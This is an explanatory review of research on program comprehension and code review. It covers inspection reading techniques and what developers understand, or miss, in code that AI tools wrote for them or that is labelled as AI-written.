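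The wrong divisor looks like an ordinary average, a sum divided by a count. It leaves two clues: `client_avg` and `active_avg` now come from the same calculation, and the program never uses `active`. A careful reader could spot these without knowing what an order is. But that reader might well treat them as untidiness, delete the unused variable and one of the two averages, and approve a program that still prints 12. If the original had computed only one average and called it `average`, the reader would have had almost nothing to spot.

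Running the program can leave most of the flaws hidden. If a reviewer tries it on the list 10, 20, 30, it prints 25 instead of 20, which reveals only the skipped record. The wrong operator and the wrong divisor make no difference because the list has no zeros, and therefore no inactive clients. The leftover total doesn't affect a first run. A thorough tester should see the line `if quantity == 0` and include a zero, but also needs to know the right answer. Someone who calculates it by dividing 60 by 5 will wrongly accept 12.

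So a textbase is enough to spot the wrong operator, at least when the names are good. For the other three flaws, the reader can learn from it what the program does, but needs information from outside the code to judge whether that is wrong.

### Checking the code against the world

Knowing the business isn't enough to catch the wrong divisor either. The name `active_avg` correctly describes what the company wants, the average for active clients, so a reader who knows this and stops at the name will miss the error in the calculation.

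This is close to a mistake that Pennington observed in her second study, which used the program about cables in a building. *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) compares what the best and worst comprehenders said while thinking aloud. All of them were experienced professionals, so experience alone can't explain the difference.

The poorest comprehenders kept almost entirely to one level. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program did what it did. They understood the details but later made mistakes about the program's goals. Others jumped from a variable name or a single action to a conclusion about the cables and buildings the program dealt with. They made many errors about the program's purpose, and a few told what Pennington calls "rather fanciful stories".

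The best comprehenders went back and forth between thinking about the code and thinking about cables, which Pennington calls cross-referencing. After working out a procedure, they translated it into a statement about cables, and if the statement made no sense, they returned to the code to find their mistake. They also made predictions from what they knew about cables and checked them against the program.

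To catch the wrong divisor by cross-referencing, a reviewer has to translate `total / clients` into "everything ordered, shared among all the clients on the list" and notice that this includes clients who ordered nothing. This depends on a correct textbase as much as on a situation model. Pennington also found that programmers connect the scattered steps of an average late, and that the weakest ones in her first study did not connect them correctly, or at all, in the time they had. A reviewer in a hurry may never get far enough to make the comparison.

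Her evidence has limits. Only half of the 40 programmers thought aloud, and she had not finished analysing the recordings when she reported the result. Cross-referencing may produce good comprehension, or people who already understand a program may find it easier to switch levels. The programmers were also trying to understand the program, not to find flaws in it. When something made no sense, they assumed they had misread the code, whereas a reviewer has to consider that the code may be wrong.

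### What experienced reviewers compare a change with

Reviewers make such comparisons at work. Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. The changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000, although a generated file accounted for much of the largest.

Gonçalves and colleagues found that reviewers often compared the change with two imagined versions of it. The expected solution is what the reviewer thinks the change will contain, based on its description, the problem it is supposed to solve or an earlier conversation with the author. The ideal solution is the best version the reviewer can think of. For example, one reviewer read the title of a change that would count "lazy loads" (cases where a program fetches data only when it needs it) and expected the author to count them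 for each request and log the result, which the code did.

A reviewer needs an expected solution to catch the wrong divisor. A reviewer who has read that the company wants the average for clients who ordered something will expect the code to divide by `active`. But the expectation is only as precise as the description it comes from. If the description is only "print the average order size", the reviewer can expect either 12 or 20 and find nothing odd about the code.

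Reviewers can also stop early because the code matches their expectations. "This is pretty much what I expected to see," one reviewer said before approving a change. Gonçalves and colleagues present this as efficient, and it probably usually is. It is riskier when the reviewer has checked only that the code has the general shape they expected, since code with the wrong divisor has the same shape as correct code.

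The reviewers also did not always try to understand everything. Some reviews covered only certain aspects or parts of a change. In the shallowest ones, the reviewer relied on evidence such as passing tests or the expertise of other reviewers. One reviewer explained that with a really big change, they trusted the automated tests to show that existing behaviour still worked. For the client-orders program, that trust would be justified only if the test data included a zero.

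Nobody planted flaws in these changes or checked what the reviewers missed. Most of the participants had been recommended as great reviewers. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled reviewers use expected and ideal solutions, but it can't show how many flaws they find that way.

*Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) gives comprehension a smaller role. Heander sat beside ten developers at a multinational company during 34 reviews, and the researchers sorted 1,159 passages from the transcripts by the question each developer seemed to be asking. Slightly under half of the questions were about understanding the code, its context or the reason for the change. Most of the others were about whether the change was good and what to do next.

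The reviews had two phases. Developers first chose a change, found out who had written it and worked out its purpose. They then moved repeatedly between understanding the code, judging it and deciding where to look next, and they rarely reconsidered the change's purpose. If that is typical, a reviewer who misunderstands the purpose at the start will probably judge all the code by the wrong standard.

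Heander and colleagues compare this process with recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that Gary Klein developed from research on fire and military commanders. According to Klein, experienced people under pressure recognise a situation as a familiar type, so they know what to expect and what usually works. They take the first action that seems likely to succeed when they imagine it, rather than listing and comparing options. If the situation doesn't match their expectations, they stop and gather more information.

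On this account, reviewers give their attention to code that looks wrong for its type. They would probably pause at the notation `orders[1:]`, but not at a sum divided by a count, unless they had a specific expectation about which clients to count. Heander and colleagues also think the theory can explain an earlier finding that experienced programmers may need up to a year to become effective reviewers at a new workplace. These programmers can already read code, so they presumably lack knowledge of the system and organisation. However, the researchers fitted the theory to their observations after making them and did not test whether it predicts which flaws reviewers miss.

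### Giving inspectors something to produce

To test whether a different way of reading catches more flaws, researchers have to change how people read and then count the flaws they find. Most such experiments come from research on inspection, a more formal kind of review that IBM developed in the 1970s. Inspectors usually search a document for defects on their own and then meet to compare their lists.

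One method, perspective-based reading, closely resembles reading to do. Each inspector takes the role of someone who will later use the document and produces what that person would need. Inspectors reading as testers write test cases, those reading as designers sketch a design, and those reading as users write a manual. An inspector writing a test case for the client-orders program would have to decide whether the right answer is 12 or 20, which would expose the wrong divisor.

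In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried the method with 12 NASA software developers in 1994 and another 14 in 1995. The developers read requirements documents, which describe in English what a program should do, so the results apply to code only by analogy. Some documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, and others described NASA's flight software. On the first day, everyone used NASA's usual reading method. On a separate day, which was two days later in the 1994 run, they each learned one of the three perspectives and applied it to documents they had not seen.

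The table shows the average share of planted defects that they found with the usual method and then with a perspective. Basili and colleagues simulated the teams by combining three people's lists, without holding team meetings. Each perspective-based team had one person from each perspective.

| Run and documents | Individuals | Simulated teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 20.6% → 24.9% | 44.3% → 52.9% |
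| 1994, NASA software | 13.6% → 13.4% | 30.1% → 31.3% |
| 1995, everyday systems | 24.6% → 32.1% | 48.2% → 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA software | 47.2% → 51.2% | 79.3% → 85.3% |

For individuals, only the 1995 improvement on everyday systems was statistically significant (p = .002). They found about two more defects per person, in documents that each contained 27 or 29. Teams improved significantly on both kinds of document in 1995. Basili and colleagues treat the 1994 run as a pilot. After it, they shortened the NASA documents and added training.

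Everyone used the new method after the old one, and no group used the old method twice, so some of the improvement could come from practice, as Basili and colleagues acknowledge. They also noticed that the more experienced developers were more likely to return to their usual method. "I reverted to what I normally do," one said. As with Détienne's prescribed and adopted purposes, people don't always use the way of reading they are assigned. If many of these developers didn't, the experiment underestimates the new method's benefit.

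It is less clear that different roles reveal different flaws. In the NASA experiment, the defects found from the three perspectives overlapped much more for the flight software than for the everyday systems. A later experiment at Lund University found no significant difference between the defects found from three perspectives, and simulations suggested that the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small differences. Producing something from the document may help reviewers whatever their role.

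A related method, defect-based reading, gives each inspector one class of defect to look for. Basili and colleagues describe an experiment by Porter and others in which people who read requirements this way did about 35% better than people with a checklist or no particular method. They were no worse at finding defects outside their assigned class, which is some evidence that an instruction to look for security flaws won't make reviewers miss ordinary bugs. But two other experiments with students did not confirm the method's advantage. The researchers who ran them noted that the students lacked experience of the subject and had too many new things to learn at once.

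The best evidence for perspective-based reading of code comes from *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999). In a study and two replications, a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom inspected code in teams of two. The perspective-based inspectors had to write down intermediate results, such as test cases, a description of what a function does or a chart of which functions call which. Their teams found more defects than teams with checklists, and spent less effort per defect.

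Laitenberger and colleagues expected this because they thought inspectors would understand the code better if they worked actively with it. That may be right, but they compared defects and effort, not comprehension. Writing a test case could work by directing attention, since it requires an inspector to look at parts of the code that someone with a checklist might skim.

### When the checklist wins

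Experiments by Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood at the University of Strathclyde point the other way. In the first, 47 students inspected object-oriented code without any special method. Nine of the 20 defects required some understanding of code outside the class under inspection, as do the delocalised plans that Letovsky and Soloway described. Six of these nine were among the eight defects that at most half of the students found, and nobody found two of them.

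This supports one part of the link between understanding and detection. A defect is harder to find when the information that exposes it is elsewhere. But the missing information was mostly about other code, such as what a method in another class returns. A reader could have all of it and still know little about the program's purpose.

Dunsmore and colleagues then designed a method that forces inspectors to understand the code. In abstraction-driven reading, the inspector starts with the classes that depend least on others and writes a short specification of what each method does, not how it does it. When a method refers to another class, the inspector has to look up the reference. In an experiment with 64 students, those who used this method did only slightly better than those who read as they liked, and the difference was not significant. However, the abstraction group found some defects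 that the other group missed.

Their third experiment compared three methods, with 23 students using each. The first group used a revised version of abstraction-driven reading. The second started from use cases, which describe something a user wants to do, such as cancelling a flight booking. These students worked out what should happen in several scenarios, then traced each one through the code to see whether it did. The third group used a checklist based on the researchers' two earlier experiments. The code contained 14 defects, eight of them delocalised.

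| Method | Average defects found, of 14 | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 minutes |
| Abstraction-driven | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 minutes |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 minutes |

In one analysis of these results, the difference between the methods fell just short of statistical significance (p = .088). *Further investigations into the development and evaluation of reading techniques* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2002) reports a significant difference, with the checklist as the most effective method. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, so the checklist group had not simply reported more issues of every kind, real or false.

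More understanding does not always lead to more detection. The checklist succeeded even though it required the least understanding, with no specifications or scenarios. One likely reason is that its questions suited the defects, because the researchers had already seen what went wrong in similar code. One question was whether the constructor (the code that sets up a new object) gives every variable a meaningful starting value, which would lead a reader straight to the leftover total. Another was whether the method matched its specification. Answering that means comparing the code with its purpose, provided the specification is good.

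Checklist users also found defects faster from the start, though they slowed down sharply after an hour. The others had to write specifications or scenarios before they could find much. More delocalised defects reached a detection rate above 60% with abstraction-driven reading than with the other methods. Defects of omission, where the code lacks something it should contain, were hard to find with every method. The missing change counter in the phone-number command is a defect of this kind.

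The Bosch and Strathclyde results do not necessarily conflict. The Bosch experiments used professionals in pairs, the Strathclyde experiments used students working alone, and the code and checklists also differed. Whether a checklist beats a task that promotes general understanding may depend on how well the checklist suits the defects in the code.

### Knowing and looking

Better comprehension doesn't reliably improve other work on programs either. Shaft and Vessey found that gains in comprehension were associated with more progress on a modification only when the programmer's likely view of the program suited the change. The level of comprehension did not predict progress, whether they measured it after the initial study period or at the end.

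They measured how much of the change a programmer had completed, not flaws, and deducted nothing for errors, which were few. But the idea that knowledge has to match the job also applies to reviewing. Knowing more about why the company wants its averages won't help a reviewer notice a plus sign that should be a minus, and a reviewer can't learn which clients the average should cover by studying the loop. A single comprehension score hides this because it combines knowledge that matters for a particular flaw with knowledge that doesn't.

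Even the right knowledge is useful only if the reviewer applies it to the right line. The chance of catching a flaw can be written as a product:

P(catch) = P(compare) × P(recognise, given the comparison)

The first term is the chance that a reviewer compares the faulty code with what it should do. The second is the chance that they then realise it is wrong, which depends on what they know. In an invented example for the wrong divisor, half of the reviewers work out what the division means and 40% of those know which clients the average is for, so 20% catch the flaw. A briefing that raises the 40% to 90% raises the catch rate to 45%. The same briefing would barely help with the wrong operator, because almost anyone who thinks about that line already knows enough. Even for the wrong divisor, no briefing can raise the catch rate above 50% as long as half of the reviewers never make the comparison.

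The two terms are not fully independent, because knowledge can prompt a comparison. It seems to have done so for van Moort and colleagues' readers, who slowed down at false sentences without being told to look for any. But those sentences stated the falsehood outright. A reviewer can see that the line `total / clients` contradicts what they know only after translating it into a statement about clients, and even a reviewer who knows what the average is for may have no reason to do that.

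None of these experiments measured both what people understood and which flaws they caught, so the size of each term is unknown for any real flaw. Researchers could use comprehension questions like Pennington's to estimate how many reviewers know enough to recognise the wrong divisor. But asking which clients the average covers tells reviewers what to check, so this method can't show how many would make the comparison unprompted.

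## How well people understand code that an AI wrote for them

Someone who has written a program by hand and got it to run usually knows a good deal about it without having studied it, because they had to make decisions along the way. In the client-orders program, they had to decide whether the list starts with a heading, when to set the total back to zero, and whether a client who ordered nothing should count towards the average. Someone who types `total / active` has normally just decided which clients the average covers, so they can check the line against that decision when they reread it.

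A person who asks an AI for the same program makes fewer of these decisions. Suppose they ask it to "print the average order size from this list", and the program prints 12. They never had to think about clients who ordered nothing, so the 12 doesn't look wrong. If they had asked for the average for only the clients who ordered something, they would have made that decision, but the AI would still have chosen when to reset the total to zero.

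Someone who prompts an AI for code may know exactly what they wanted and very little about the code they got. This is nearly the opposite of a reader who can follow every line but can't explain why the program treats zeros differently. The people who understood programs best in Pennington's research relied on both kinds of knowledge. Researchers have begun to measure such differences when people work with AI. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a method that scores people's understanding of the process separately from their understanding of the solution.

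### Cognitive debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking on debt, because it saves time at first and causes trouble later. The terms "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" extend the comparison to understanding. A developer who accepts code from an AI saves time writing it, but may have to spend time later working out what it does.

Writers use "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" for several different things. In Margaret-Anne Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses "comprehension debt" for the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. Other writers use the terms for a decline in a person's own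 skills or mental effort.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) has the most useful definition of cognitive debt for studying review. A person has cognitive debt if they don't understand a system well enough for a specific task, so the debt depends on what they have to do next. Someone who prompted for the client-orders program may understand it well enough to change the label it prints, but not to explain why the second month's figure is twice the first.

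### Errors planted in people's own code

Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 students, researchers and professional developers. Each person had three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice from customer type and order size. They wrote the code for one task by hand, produced the code for another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Which task they did in which way varied from person to person. The chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT.

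The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the two programs a person had produced, and also showed them a solution to the third task that they had not seen before, which contained five errors. Typical errors were an off-by-one number, a reversed condition, or a plus sign in place of a minus. People marked every error they could find, with only the task description next to the code to help them.

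| Code | Errors found | Average time on the program | Modelled time per error | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the LLM | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s | 12.7% |

The modelled time is the time a person spent per error found, adjusted for differences between people, tasks and task order. By this measure, unseen code took about 2.7 times as long as self-written code (87.2 / 32.5). One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison. The difference between self-written and LLM code was much smaller, though statistically significant (p = .043). People also raised fewer false alarms in code they had produced, so they did not find more errors there just by marking more lines.

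Programming took 14 and a half minutes on average with the chatbot and nearly 25 minutes without it. People spent only half a minute longer looking for errors in the chatbot's code than in their own, so they kept almost all the time they had saved. But they missed 28 of the 140 errors planted in the chatbot's code, compared with 16 of 140 in their own. In a real project, dealing with the extra missed errors could take far longer than the ten minutes saved.

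Producing code with a chatbot still left people much better prepared than reading only the task description. They had written prompts, judged the answers and fitted the code into a working program. A reviewer who did not write the prompts has done none of this and is closer to someone who has read only the task description.

### How much of the advantage was memory

For each error they marked, people said whether they had remembered the original code or had to think about it. On average, they said they had remembered it for 59.3% of the errors they found in self-written code and 34.3% of those they found in LLM code.

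By a rough calculation, leaving out the errors people remembered shrinks the gap in detection rates between self-written and LLM code from 8.5 percentage points to about three. People found 124 of the 140 errors in self-written code, about 74 of them by remembering. They found 50 of the other 66, or 76%. In LLM code they found 112 of 140 errors, about 38 of them by remembering. They found 74 of the other 102, or 73%. In unseen code, where they had nothing to remember, they found 67%.

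This calculation relies on people's own reports, and the errors they remembered may have been ones they would have found anyway. "Remembering" could also refer to different kinds of memory. Someone who recalls typing `>=` and notices that the line now has `>` needs to remember only the surface form, while a remembered decision that a customer who spends exactly 500 euros should get the discount is part of a situation model. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may partly have measured recall, and argue that memory and comprehension both contribute to cognitive debt.

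The difference matters for code review, though. In this experiment, a program was correct when its author last saw it, and someone else then changed it, so anyone who remembered the wording could spot the change. When an author or an AI makes a mistake, it is normally in the code from the start. The code then looks exactly as the person remembers it, and only knowledge of what it should do will expose the mistake. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the advantage authors have when checking their own work, at least for short programs they wrote less than an hour or two earlier.

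### Small tasks, local errors and a weak model

Other features of the experiment could have made the loss of understanding look smaller than it would be in practice. Each task required a single method that a person could read in full within a couple of minutes. No error depended on code in a distant part of a large system, unlike the mistake with the change counter in the personnel database. Three participants said they saw little or no difference for tasks this small but expected one for larger programs.

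Most of the errors were like the wrong operator in the client-orders program. Finding some of them required comparing the code with its purpose, for instance if the invoice calculation used the wrong type of customer, but the description on the screen gave that purpose, and nobody needed to know anything else about the business. Unlike the error in the phone-number command, none of them was an omission.

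The model was also weak. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their own hardware to protect people's data, and switched off its reasoning mode to get faster answers. When they tested it ten times on the grade calculator, its first attempt was wrong every time. Participants who had to find and fix such mistakes probably learned more about the code than they would have from a model that got it right. The researchers point out that a better model could also help people understand the code, by writing it closer to what they expect.

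In an analysis that Oertel and colleagues had not planned in advance, people were slower to find errors when more of their final code came from the chatbot, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. The effect was strongest for people who did both. Ten participants, including one who said "tests pass, zap, done", reported checking the generated code only superficially.

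Most people had some idea of how well they understood their code. They rated their understanding of each program from 1 to 5 before they knew they would be searching for errors, and those who gave higher ratings found errors faster. But 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings gave both programs the same score, so many developers may not notice a difference in understanding of this size, or may not think it worth mentioning.

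### Letting an agent edit the files

A coding agent edits a program's files directly, so the user doesn't have to copy code in as they would with a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. Half worked with an agent that proposed edits to their files, which they could accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that refused to write the game and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

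Afterwards, the students answered twelve multiple-choice questions about their own code. Another LLM had tailored the questions to each student's submission. The table shows the share of correct answers and the effect size d, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Type of question | Example | Agent | Chatbot | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Which of these functions are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
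| Own code | Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | What is the main purpose of this function? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Change | What would happen if this element had a different ID? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The agent group did significantly worse on every type except the last. It did worst on recognising its own code, where guessing alone would be right 50% of the time. If students guessed whenever they did not know, the agent group knew the answer about 19% of the time, and the chatbot group about 92%.

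### What the four types of question measure

The questions about names and own code mainly test memory for the code's wording. The two snippets in an own-code question do the same thing in different ways, so a student could fully understand the program and still not know which version it contains. Schmalhofer and Glavanov used the same idea when they compared original sentences with paraphrases. The largest loss in the experiment was therefore in memory for wording, which matters least for deciding whether code is correct.

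Even that result may exaggerate the difference between the groups. A student who had written code by hand could recognise their own habits, such as how they name variables, without remembering the particular line. The agent group had no such clue, because an AI had written both the original and the alternative. Balepur and colleagues found that two students who had not seen the code could not guess the answers from its style, but they did not know the author's habits.

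Questions about purpose look like Pennington's questions about goals, and the agent group's lower score on them is the best sign in this experiment of a weaker situation model. But these questions are about the purpose of small pieces of code, such as the function that draws the board, which keeps the display in line with the current state of the game. Another is about how a style rule selects parts of the page, which tests knowledge of CSS rather than of the game. No question covers the rules of the game, which both groups had read in the instructions.

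The questions about change are the hardest to classify. One is about what would happen if a loop left out the last row of the board. This concerns control flow, which belongs to the program model. Another is about what would happen if an element's ID no longer matched the one the rest of the code looks for. To answer it, a student has to connect two files, which is closer to data flow, and Pennington put data flow in the situation model. Someone who knows web programming could also answer both questions from the code shown with each, without already knowing the program. That may be why the two groups scored the same.

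The students in the agent group were clearly less familiar with their code and somewhat less able to say what its parts were for. But when they had the relevant code in front of them, they could predict the effect of a change as well as students who had written most of it themselves. These results therefore don't justify concluding that the agent group had a textbase but no situation model. A reviewer also has the code in front of them, so the null result on prediction is more relevant to review than the large difference in recall.

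Balepur and colleagues then gave everyone 20 minutes to add features to their game, this time with only the restricted chatbot. The groups did about equally well. According to a statistical model, this was because two effects cancelled out. The agent group started with more complete games, which raised its score by about 18 percentage points, but understood the code less well, which lowered its score by about 20 points. Nobody assigned students to different levels of understanding, so these estimates are less reliable than the comparison between the groups.

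### Accepting edits with and without looking

Among students who used the agent, those who at some point accepted its changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly. Those who at some point sent the next prompt instead, which accepted the previous edits automatically, answered 62% correctly. The agent group as a whole averaged about 67%. The chatbot group, who had written the code, averaged about 84%, so even the agent users who accepted changes file by file scored lower than they did.

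Only seven students reviewed file by file and six accepted edits automatically, and some used more than one method. Those who reviewed file by file had also scored higher on an earlier web programming test (71% against 60%). An analysis that adjusted for these scores still linked automatic acceptance to lower comprehension. But the students chose how to review, so those who looked at each file may already have wanted to understand the code.

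Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better games, while nearly all students who used the agent built good games regardless of prior knowledge. In both groups, however, prior knowledge predicted how well students understood their code. A working program is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it could check it.

### The code itself and the code around it

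Four more experiments compared people working with and without AI, but they tested knowledge of different things.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people, including 14 professional developers, work on one task with any AI tools they liked and another with none. An LLM then asked them technical questions about the code they had produced. With AI, people completed more than twice as much of the task, so they had more code to answer questions about.

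In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn an unfamiliar tool. They asked 52 regular Python users to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the average scores in its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026).

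In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 graduate students add two features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines. The students added the first feature without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, and answered questions about the application after each.

| Study | People | What the test covered | With AI | Without AI |
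|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Errors in code they had produced | 80% | 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Code they had produced | 67% (agent) | 84% (restricted chatbot) |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 | Code they had produced | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | The library they had used | 50% | 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | The program they had extended | 48% | 52% |

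The difference in comprehension that Qiao and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = .59), although Copilot roughly halved the time students needed for the first part of the feature and raised the number of tests their code passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Alakmeh and colleagues did not find a major difference in comprehension either. Their 21 students, some using ChatGPT, added user registration to a web shop with more than 200 files, then sketched how its parts fitted together and answered questions about details.

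AI appears to reduce people's knowledge of the code it writes for them, but it doesn't reliably reduce their knowledge of the surrounding program. This is plausible because students in both conditions had to find out where the new feature belonged. One student with Copilot said they had used it mainly to search through the code. But the two experiments without a clear difference were by far the smallest, with 15 and 21 people, which is too few to rule out a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

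The order of the tasks could also have hidden a loss of understanding in the study by Qiao and colleagues. Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour with the same application, so they should have known the application better by then. If familiarity raised their scores and Copilot lowered them, the two effects could have cancelled out. Students may also have been tired by the second test, which would have lowered their scores with Copilot.

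Alakmeh and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences between individual developers, and they describe three types. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made their changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers worked out a plan and relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI but understood little, and struggled when they had to build a similar login feature without help. The descriptions are convincing, but the researchers derived the types partly from how well people had understood and performed. Differences in comprehension between the types are therefore expected, and the study cannot show that relying on AI caused them.

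Qiao and colleagues found a similar split in behaviour. While using Copilot, the eight students with the highest comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the higher-scoring students spent 8%. Going back to the program to see how the new code fitted in may have helped comprehension more than reading the AI's answers, or the students who already understood the program may have found it easier to go back.

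Having an AI write code may weaken people's ability to find errors more than their ability to read the code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the difference between the groups was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. They suggest that people without AI ran into more errors while programming and learned from fixing them. Five of the participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues likewise said that their own mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted errors. People who have an AI write the code can read the result but miss the practice of fixing their own mistakes.

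### What people were trying to do

Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment by telling participants that it was about code quality and efficiency, and did not mention the search for errors until the programming was over. Balepur and colleagues also did not mention the comprehension questions or the extra features while students were building the game. Both experiments therefore show how much people learn about code when they are only trying to get it to work.

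Détienne expected people to build a situation model when they read a program in order to do something with it, because they need one to act. An AI removes much of that need. Students with the agent had the same task as students with the restricted chatbot, but the agent left them less of it to do, and they could finish without working out how the code should behave. One of them said, "I didn't have to think at all."

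People might learn more if they knew they would have to understand the code later. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and others, each with 172 people. People who relied on an external aid did better on the task but worse on an unexpected memory test. When people had to use the aid but knew about the test, the loss in memory almost disappeared.

Announcing a test does not always have this effect. Shen and Tamkin told participants that a quiz would follow, but the AI group did clearly worse. They also told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so people had little reason to slow down and study the code. A developer with a deadline who knows they may have to maintain the code later is in a similar position.

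Quiz scores differed greatly depending on how people used the assistant, although the groups were very small. Four people had the AI write all the code and averaged 39%. Two others also had the AI write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. People who had no AI averaged 67%. The two who asked questions took only about four and a half minutes longer than the four who asked none, but they may simply have been more capable or more curious.

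## How reviewers read a change they believe an AI wrote

A reviewer who did not prompt the AI had no part in writing its code, just as they would have had no part in writing a colleague's. The review can still differ, because an AI may write code that a colleague would not have written, and because a reviewer who believes an AI wrote a change may read it differently, whatever the change contains.

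In everyday work, AI-written code and the belief that an AI wrote it usually come together. Researchers can separate their effects by showing people identical code and changing only the label that names its author. Without a label, many readers never think about the author. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, most of them students, faulty Java code from GitHub Copilot and told only half of them where it came from. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI had written it.

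### Human-written code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recruited 32 practitioners with an average of seven years' experience from 20 software organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers adapted the files from two open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written the code, and then planted faults and untidy code in them.

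In two of the four files, one or two passages carried a comment labeling them as LLM-generated. The comment named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave a date and the prompt supposedly used. Each labeled passage was also highlighted. The labels rotated, so some people read a passage with a label and others read the same passage without one.

An eye tracker recorded fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause, here longer than 200 milliseconds, in which the reader takes in one spot. A saccade is the quick jump between fixations. Khojah and colleagues used total fixation time to measure how long people spent on a passage, and saccade length to measure how thoroughly they read it, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming.

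People spent longer on code labelled as AI-written, mainly when it was complex. Six lines with nested conditions took about 15 seconds without the label and 5 seconds more with it. On a 25-line passage the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. On very short or simple passages it made no real difference. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccade lengths hardly changed, so by that measure they had only spent more time on it.

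Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," one explained. The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic.

### What the extra seconds could mean

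Someone may look at a passage for 40 seconds because they are working out what it is for, rereading a confusing line, or checking the code against the prompt, which only the labelled version displayed. The eye tracker records the same long fixation time in each case, so it can't show whether the reader built a situation model. The labelled version also included highlighting along with the claim about the author, and either the highlighting or the prompt could have drawn attention by itself.

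Saccade length is an equally indirect measure of understanding. Short jumps are consistent with reading the code line by line and building only a textbase. To catch the wrong divisor in the client-orders program, a reviewer has to connect the division with the loop several lines above it, which may take some long jumps. Finding the same average saccade length for labelled and unlabelled code therefore doesn't establish that people understood both equally well.

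The experiment also does not show whether the extra time was useful. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and they did not count the faults participants found.

### Looking at tests, and repairing code

*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier eye-tracking study, had ten students review six bug fixes to a charting program. An automatic repair tool, much simpler than an LLM, had produced two of the fixes, and people had written the other four. The researchers labelled the fixes regardless of their real source, attributing three at random to the tool and three to an invented programmer.

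Students looked more at the code when they thought a person had written the fix, and more at the tests when they thought a repair tool had. The evidence for this shift is thin. The paper reports a p-value below .05 for its main statistic, F(1, 5) = 2.149, but the correct value is about .20, although a separate comparison of attention to the code was significant. A shift towards tests would make sense, since repair tools often produced fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Students spent almost the same time on both kinds of fix (350 and 348 seconds) and were right about equally often (60% and 65%).

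Khojah and colleagues gave their participants no tests, so people who distrusted the labelled code could only look at the code itself or the prompt. With tests, they might have spent some of the additional time on those instead.

In Tang and colleagues' study, participants had to find and fix the bugs in three small projects, and they could run the code and use Copilot. Those who knew that Copilot had written the code did fix more of the bugs, 58% compared with 45% for the others (p = .04). They also reported more effort and seemed to trace connections through the code more often.

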